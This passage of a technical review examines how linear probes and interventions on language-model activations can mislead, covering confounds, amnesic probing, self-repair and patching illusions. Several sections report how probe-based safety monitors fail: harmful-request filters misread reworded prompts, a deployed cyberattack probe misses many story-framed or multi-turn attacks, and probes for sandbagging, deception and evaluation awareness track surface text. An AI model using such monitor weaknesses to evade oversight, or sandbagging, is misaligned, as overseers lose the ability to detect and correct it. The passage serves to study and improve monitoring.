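Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* whether Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has separate representations for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished the three with 100% accuracy.

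But "deductive" and "from LogiQA" are labels for the same 250 questions, so a probe for the source of a question also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in obvious ways, such as the number of answers offered, which is two in αNLI and four in the others. Even without αNLI, the probe separated the other two almost perfectly, so differences in wording or topic are enough to tell the benchmarks apart.

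Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each activation h from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response, and kept only what the regression could not predict:

r = h − ĥ(source, options, length)

On what remained after the regression, the probe scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation, but the experiment doesn't support this. Since source and label coincide, subtracting everything the source predicts also subtracts everything the label predicts. In effect, the regression moves the averages of the three groups to the same point, so a linear probe would fall to about chance even if the model did represent deduction as such. They acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and they leave for later a milder version that controls only for options and length.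 We therefore can't tell from their data whether Qwen3-14B distinguishes kinds of reasoning. Testing that would take questions of all three kinds in one format and with similar vocabulary, which they also recommend.

### Harmful requests

Several groups have proposed probes as low-compute filters for harmful prompts, citing nearly perfect accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found accuracy above 98% for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models when they trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested them on held-out prompts from both. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

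To find out what the probes relied on, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "harmless". They then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for probes whose harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

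| Model | Harmful dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The probes flagged most of the cleaned prompts as harmful, but classified most of them as harmless after they were rephrased. They had evidently learned how the requests in these datasets are worded. Individual words also triggered false alarms on 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

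Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on datasets of harmful prompts that were not used in training. The accuracy of one probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4%. This result is harder to interpret because the new test set contained only harmful prompts. The probe classified nearly all of them as harmless, but it might still have given them higher scores than harmless prompts, in which case a different threshold would have separated the two.

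### Text that names the behaviour

A similar problem affects probes for misbehaviour. To get examples of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), a researcher may instruct a model to underperform. A probe can then detect the instruction in the text rather than the sandbagging itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the experimenters filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to misbehave without putting it into words. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. Chance is 0.5, so the sandbagging probe did little better than guessing, though the training may have changed more than the models' wording.

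The identity of the model that wrote the text can also be a confound. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained sandbagging detectors on text embeddings rather than the suspect model's activations. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They could also tell two honest models apart.

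### One concept, 36 prompts

A model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so researchers look for signs of "evaluation awareness" in activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B separate evaluation prompts from real-world ones, and suggested that the model represents the difference. A common version of the method, which needs no training, subtracts the average activation on prompts that read like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation, and uses the result as a direction. The score is the distance between AUROC and 0.5 at the best layer.

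Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the choice of prompts affects a probe's results. He wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then tested all 36 pairs with identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing the prompts. Extreme correlations can easily arise by chance with only four models, but the slopes were similar when he recomputed them on separate halves of the test items. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

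The directions also varied with the framings. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. When the framings differed, the cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then asked how reliably such scores rank models. With k pairs of framings and n sets of test items, the reliability is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

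Here σ²_m is the variance due to real differences between models. The term σ²_mw measures how much the ranking of the models changes with the framing, σ²_mi measures how much it changes with the test items, and σ²_res is the remainder. Differences between models made up only 0.8% of the total variance. With one framing and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018, while researchers usually want 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If the models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine framings would reach 0.80. The variances Noël measured in another model family, OLMo-2, gave an estimate of ten framings.

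The "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real user requests, so a word-count classifier separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions that Noël made meaningless by randomly flipping the sign of each example's contribution still reached 70–116% of the published scores he checked. He doesn't conclude that models lack a representation of being tested, and at least one earlier finding mostly held up. In a study of 15 models, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when he corrected for picking the best layer.

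### Correct answers and likely answers

Probes for truth or correctness face a subtler confound, because a good model usually gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such probes track this probability. In their terms, an answer's "basin" is the set of all continuations that amount to that answer, such as every route by which a model can reach "42", and its mass is their total probability. For multiple-choice questions, they estimated the mass from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

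Two correctness probes were trained with the same labels but different questions. The first was trained on pairs in which the correct answer had much more probability mass than the wrong one, and the second on pairs in which it had much less. Both were then used to choose answers to the same new questions. Across four models and three datasets, the first probe always did better than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and the second always did worse.

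In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to give the higher score to the one to which the model assigned more probability. For example, if a model gave the correct answer a probability of 50% and the wrong ones 30%, 15% and 5%, a probe could be trained to score the 30% answer above the 15% one. Even without correct answers in its training data, such a probe on Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer its highest score on 78.0% of new ARC-Challenge questions, against 50.0% for the baseline.

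These results are evidence against the idea that the probes detect correctness independently of the model's preferences, but they don't show whether the probes track probability or what the model treats as true. In pairs where the model gives a wrong answer more probability, it presumably also treats that answer as true, so either kind of probe would favor it. The model might also have a separate representation of truth that these probes didn't detect. Most of the experiments used fixed lists of answers, and results may differ for open-ended questions.

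### Remedies

Matched pairs are meant to differ only in the property being probed. They rule out topic, source and length as explanations for a probe's accuracy, but the probe may still be detecting the words that differ. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, first used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A probe for moral content reached about 95% accuracy on OLMo-2 1B after only 4,000 steps of pretraining, perhaps because words like "betrayed" are enough to identify the label. The next set used milder words whose moral significance depends on the rest of the sentence, as in lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. A classifier that used only how often each word appears still reached 63%, because when a pair differs in one word, that word helps predict the label.

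Holding out words or templates deals with this problem. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The probes transferred, which they could not have done if they had only learned a list of words. They might still depend on the style of the sentences. Reblitz-Richardson describes stricter tests that hold out individual words or use paraphrases, but did not run them.

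If a probe still works on paraphrased text, it does not depend on one way of writing. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and internet slang. They trained probes for correctness on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average when they tested the probes on the other styles, but by only 0.03 when they tested them on medical specialties absent from training.

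Moving to other exam datasets lowered performance more, by 0.12 for one and 0.21 for the other, and differences in question format did not explain the loss. Transfer between datasets is a demanding test because a probe can't rely on the quirks of a single dataset. But style, topic and difficulty all change at once, so if the probe fails, we can't tell which change caused it. Mishra and colleagues think this is why earlier studies disagree about whether models have a stable "truth direction". A success can also mislead if both datasets share a confound. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by training deception probes on instructed dishonesty or simple role-play and testing them in very different, more realistic settings.

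Mishra and colleagues also found that their probe did no better than the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. This fits Yu and colleagues' suspicion that correctness probes mostly recover the model's own preference among answers.

### Probes that work under changed conditions

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that careful design can make probes much more robust. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every test set differed from the training data. A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request may barely affect the score of a very long prompt. The design they chose computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. They trained it only on prompts without long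 context. The table compares the probes' error rates (in per cent) with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
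| Missed attacks from automated red-teaming | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |

The harmless security questions resemble attacks on the surface, as Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts did, but the selected probe flagged few of them. One likely reason is that its training data included similar harmless questions. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

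The random seed can also affect a probe's quality. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003. Changing the design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025, more than 13 times as much. Results still varied a good deal between seeds, and the probe that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they had picked, so comparing two probes with one seed each could be misleading.

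A probe can also be a useful filter without reading harmfulness. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the request, then read the activations there. They tested on datasets held out of training, drawn from 13 benchmarks. The instruction raised AUROC by up to about four points on average, and it worked about as well with the classes named "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". On a Gemma model with little agreement between datasets, an instruction raised transfer from 0.74 to 0.93. David and Fomin state that they don't claim the probe reads harmfulness.

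### When a failed probe shows absence

A probe may also fail because the test was too weak. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, imagine an auditor who checks the same model for gender bias on three sets of text. Her probe gets an AUC of 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". It gets 0.70 on realistic text, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions.

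Their theory treats the activations of marked sentences as two bell-shaped clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart. Unmarked sentences fall around the midpoint and carry no information about the label. If a share α of the sentences is marked, the best possible AUC is

AUC_max = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences are marked, one is, or neither is. In the six models Hai and Li measured, s was at least 8, so both values of Φ are close to 1. With 30% of sentences marked, even a perfect probe then reaches only about 0.755, and the auditor's 0.70 is a strong result. A more complex probe wouldn't help, because under these assumptions the limit applies to every classifier.

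Whether a test could have found the signal also depends on its size. If a probe is only guessing, its AUC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples has a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

With 50 of each, σ₀ is 0.058, so the auditor's 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a signal at the 5% significance level, AUC_max must exceed 0.5 by about 2.49 σ₀, or 0.144. If only 10% of sentences are marked, AUC_max is about 0.595, so the auditor would need about 230 sentences rather than a hundred. Hai and Li found that cross-validation makes chance results more variable, so they multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of sentences needed. Their shortcut for the sample size, here n ≈ (2.05 × 2.49 / (sα))², assumes weak signals. For s = 8 it gives about 40 sentences, far fewer than the 230 the full condition requires.

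A failed probe is therefore evidence of absence only if the test was large enough to detect a signal of a stated size. If it wasn't, Hai and Li recommend reporting the audit as "underpowered" rather than the model as "unbiased". Even a large test only rules out signals that the chosen kind of probe could find at the chosen layer and position. The controls must also leave the signal in place. Sahoo and colleagues' regression had already removed any average difference between the three kinds of reasoning, so more data would not have helped their probe on the remainders. They also tried to change the model's reasoning by pushing activations from one group towards another, but they used at most 15 questions. The chosen direction corrected 40.0% of the answers, against 31.7% for random directions. With so few questions, this difference is little more than one answer, which is too little evidence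 to show an effect or to rule one out.

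## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even if a probe passes all these checks and does read grammatical number, the model may not use number to produce its output. Training rewards a network for using helpful information but often does little to remove the rest. A property can therefore remain in the activations because it came in with the word vectors, or because it correlates with something else that the model uses.

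### Decoding a useless property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, they kept only the 70,000 or so training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a model choose an answer. They built similar datasets with only singular subjects or only singular objects. They then probed the encoders with sentences that varied in the property held constant in training.

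A tense probe scored 82.8% on an LSTM trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Chance was 50%. For subject number, the scores were 78.8% and 79.5%. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialized vectors, the tense scores fell to about 63%, but the two models still hardly differed. The ordinary model may well use tense, but the probe would score about the same if it didn't.

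In a second experiment, the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe detected which strings contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, even though the letter was irrelevant to the task. Models with fewer hidden units retained less of this information. None of these models was a transformer, but the argument doesn't depend on the architecture.

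### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its task. They applied the method to BERT's word predictions:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Its weight matrix W has one row per label.
2. Project every activation h onto the space that W ignores: h′ = (I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W) h. Then Wh′ = 0, so the classifier's scores no longer depend on the word.
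3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass what remains to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the losses.

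The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). With a single direction θ, the projection is

h′ = h − (θ · h / θ · θ) θ

In the earlier two-entry example, θ was (2, −1), the activation at "key" was (1, 0.5) and the one at "keys" was (−1, 0.5). The projection turns these activations into (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0). The old probe now gives both the same probability, but a new classifier could still separate them along (1, 2). INLP therefore has to repeat the procedure, and may end up removing a great deal.

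The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the model could see the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
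| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need at that point. Probes found them with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the same answer, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. The probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, but removing those harmed word prediction most.

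Elazar and colleagues report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because they tested only six properties and their methods removed very different numbers of directions. After subtracting the loss caused by removing random directions, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.6, which is also far from significant with six properties.

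A null result at the last layer applies only to the steps after it. BERT might have used phrase boundaries earlier, and accuracy did fall when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundaries from middle layers. Later layers can also restore what a projection removes, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find and the later layers are not linear. When they left the words visible and removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal.

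### Did the removal work?

Removing a property tells us whether the model uses it only if the intervention removes all of the property (completeness) and nothing else (selectivity). In the experiments with control tasks, selectivity instead meant a difference between two accuracies. Elazar and colleagues checked selectivity by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for five of the six properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, where INLP had evidently removed other useful information as well.

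In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reproduced the original experiments, and their results suggest that the accuracy losses first reported were far too large. They compared INLP with two methods that remove only one direction per label. Mean projection removes the difference between the average activation for a label and the average for all the others. LEACE is a related method that provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property. The table gives word accuracy in per cent after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

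| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. With the other methods, targeted removal always hurt performance more than random removal. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

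### Correlated features

Removing fewer directions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the intended feature alone would give it perfect accuracy. The proof covers linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the correlated feature also predicts the correct label for those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin.

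One illustration is a model that predicts people's profession without using gender. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes profession and the second encodes gender, and the model uses only the sign of the first. Because profession and gender are correlated in the data, a gender probe learns the direction (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). Two people with the same profession but different genders have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projecting out the probe's direction moves these to (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1), so the model now gets the first person's profession wrong and the second's right. An experimenter would see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the model had used gender.

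The same thing happened with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. Kumar and colleagues trained it to recognise contradictions using only examples that did not differ in negation, so that it could not learn to rely on words like "never". Then they used INLP to remove negation from its activations. Accuracy eventually dropped to chance unless contradiction and negation were uncorrelated in the data used for the removal.

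Comparing the loss with that from removing random directions doesn't catch this error, because removing a direction that contains part of the task feature usually does more harm than removing a random one. Giving the labels back is a better check, but it isn't conclusive, because a label that correlates with the task can partly replace the lost task feature. The best protection is to break the correlation in the data before training the probe.

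### Completeness against selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned completeness and selectivity into numbers. They trained separate validation probes on data that the intervention had not used, and balanced that data so that the target property and another property were independent. For an intervention meant to change a singular subject to a plural one,

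completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the validation probe's distribution over singular and plural after the intervention, and P* puts all the probability on plural. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the intervention is only meant to erase number, P* is an even split, and a rescaling keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the property that should stay the same,

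selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest change possible. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is what they call reliability. For example, suppose the probe for the subject says "plural" with a probability of 0.9 after the change, while its probability that the nearest noun is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Completeness is 0.9, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.95, or about 0.79, and reliability is about 0.84.

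They tested six methods on subject-verb agreement, with the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb as the property that should stay unchanged. INLP and RLACE remove information that a linear probe can read. AlterRep pushes activations to the opposite side of the decision boundaries of a series of linear probes, much like Hao and Linzen's intervention. The other three methods are nonlinear. They train a small neural network as a probe, then search for a small change to the activation that flips the number the probe predicts. The table gives the best reliability of each kind of method in each model's last layer.

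| Model | Best linear method | Best nonlinear method |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.84 (AlterRep) | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 (RLACE) | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.74 (INLP) | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.84 (INLP) | 0.92 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.75 (INLP) | 0.95 |

With every method, stronger settings made the intervention more complete but less selective. Nonlinear interventions were more reliable than linear ones except in BERT's last three layers. More complete interventions had larger effects on the choice of verb. But the nonlinear methods had their largest effects at settings stronger than the most reliable ones, where selectivity had already dropped, so the intervention with the largest effect isn't necessarily the best evidence.

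The validation probes in this comparison were neural networks, which could have favored the nonlinear methods, since those are designed to fool a neural network. But Canby and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the comparison with linear validation probes. A more serious limit is that they measured selectivity on only one other property, the grammatical number of one noun. An intervention that preserved that property could get a perfect selectivity score even if it destroyed everything else in the activation.

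### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. If moving them towards "plural" makes the model write "are", the change was sufficient to alter the verb, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. The direction might overlap with whatever raises the logit of "are", even if activations hardly vary along the steering direction when the model reads ordinary sentences. Methods that learn which subspace to patch, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), can more easily find directions like this.

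Ablation tests whether something is necessary. If accuracy falls when an experimenter removes only one direction, the model needed that direction for those inputs. If accuracy stays the same, the model may not use the direction, or something else may have made up for the loss. For example, the network from the discussion of non-identifiability copies its input to two units and outputs "yes" if either is on. Either unit is sufficient for a "yes", so neither is necessary, and ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that the network uses neither.

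### Self-repair

Language models can compensate for an ablation. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using three attention heads known as name movers to copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

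McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They distinguished a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the most likely token, from its total effect, which includes the response of later layers. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower that token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, so the compensation can't be explained entirely by dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

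Some of the compensation for an ablation comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so if an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this makes up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect, on average, on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest.

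The word "repair" suggests that backup components switch on when they detect damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were responding to the ablated component all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed their signal by degrees. At λ = 1 a core neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes the value it would have for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component to the right answer was close to a straight line:

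E(λ) = own + γλ

A component that switched on only after a failure would show a bend instead of a straight line. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well. Of 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the component works against the core. Under the formula, a backup can look inactive. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the core's signal is gone, and 2 when the signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

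On this account, setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value from another prompt means choosing different values of λ, often without knowing what they are. Two ablations of the same component can therefore give different results even if both are done correctly. How much the model compensates also depends on which other components have been removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle (2026)* describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, but by the tenth, the heads that normally suppress copied tokens had almost stopped doing so.

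Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known components. They then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. For the name movers, this ranking separated the eight documented backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best score computed only on the intact model. The AUROC fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not just picking out heads that react to any disturbance. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The same precaution matters for ablations of induction heads, where a small drop in performance could mean that other heads have taken over. But the method starts from a set of components already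 known to matter. If a first ablation has no effect and nobody knows what might be compensating, the result remains ambiguous.

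## Can an intervention report an effect that the network does not produce?

Self-repair can make a component look unused when the model relies on it. The opposite error can occur when a patch changes the output exactly as predicted, even though the unpatched network never uses the information that the patch copies. The risk is greatest when an experimenter trains the patch to produce the predicted change.

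### Patching part of a state

Activation patching can replace a whole activation, but a property such as grammatical number probably takes up only a few directions in it, each spread over many neurons. Let h_b and h_s be the activations at the same layer and position for a base input and a source input. To patch only those directions, an experimenter replaces h_b in the base run with

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

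The columns of the matrix P are perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying the difference h_s − h_b by PPᵀ keeps the part that lies along these directions and discards the rest. The patched state therefore matches the source along the columns of P and the base in every direction perpendicular to them. With a single direction d, the patch adds (d · (h_s − h_b)) d to the base. If P has as many columns as the activation has entries, the patch replaces the whole state with h_s.

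Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns P. It comes from a framework called causal abstraction. In this framework, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. Take the earlier example in which GPT-2 has to work out who received the drink. One possible algorithm first determines whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and then answers with the name in the other position. To look for the first step's result in the network, DAS works as follows:

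1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of columns for P.
2. Take a base such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and a source such as "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to".
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give its variable the value from the source. In the source, the repeated name came first. The algorithm therefore rules out the first name in the base, "Mary", and answers "John".
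4. Patch the network using the current P, and adjust P by gradient descent to make "John" more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat this for many pairs, then test P on new ones.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the same answer as the algorithm does when its variable is changed. An IIA of 100% means the algorithm predicted the network's answer under every intervention tried.

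### The subspace illusion

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept, but nothing later in the network uses it. The network outputs the second coordinate, which is 0 for every input. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0).

| Patch | Patched state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
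| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The patch along (1, 1)/√2 measures a difference of √2, all of it from the first coordinate, and adds √2 times that direction, which gives the vector (1, 1). The patch therefore changes the second coordinate, which the network uses, because of a difference in the first, which it does not use. No input moves the second coordinate away from 0, but an experimenter who saw only this patch would conclude that the network uses the concept here.

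Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the first coordinate is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching along either direction alone has no effect, because the network does not use the disconnected direction and there is no difference to copy along the dormant one. If the patched direction makes an angle α with the disconnected one, the effect is proportional to cos α sin α. This is greatest at 45°, so training for a large effect favours an equal mixture of the two directions.

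Feed-forward layers allow many such mixtures. In the smallest GPT-2, each layer has 3,072 feed-forward neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the neurons of layer 8, at the last token of sentences like the one about Mary and John. This layer lies between the heads that write the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use it, but an earlier analysis found that the layer itself contributed little. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A reduction above 100% means that the patch reversed the model's average preference.

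| Place | What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 neurons | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| | All neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | The same without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| | Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

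Patching one direction in the neurons' activations removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching all the neurons slightly strengthened it. The test sentences used new names and a new template, so the effect was not merely due to overfitting to the training examples. Makelov and colleagues then trained a direction on a layer with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output, which had an even larger effect. Such a direction evidently exists because of the layer's position in the network, not because of what the layer has learned.

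They expect to find similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They advise running DAS on the residual stream instead, because everything the model has computed so far at a position passes through it, and checking the direction in other ways too. The direction they found there passed one such check, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to.

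### The reply

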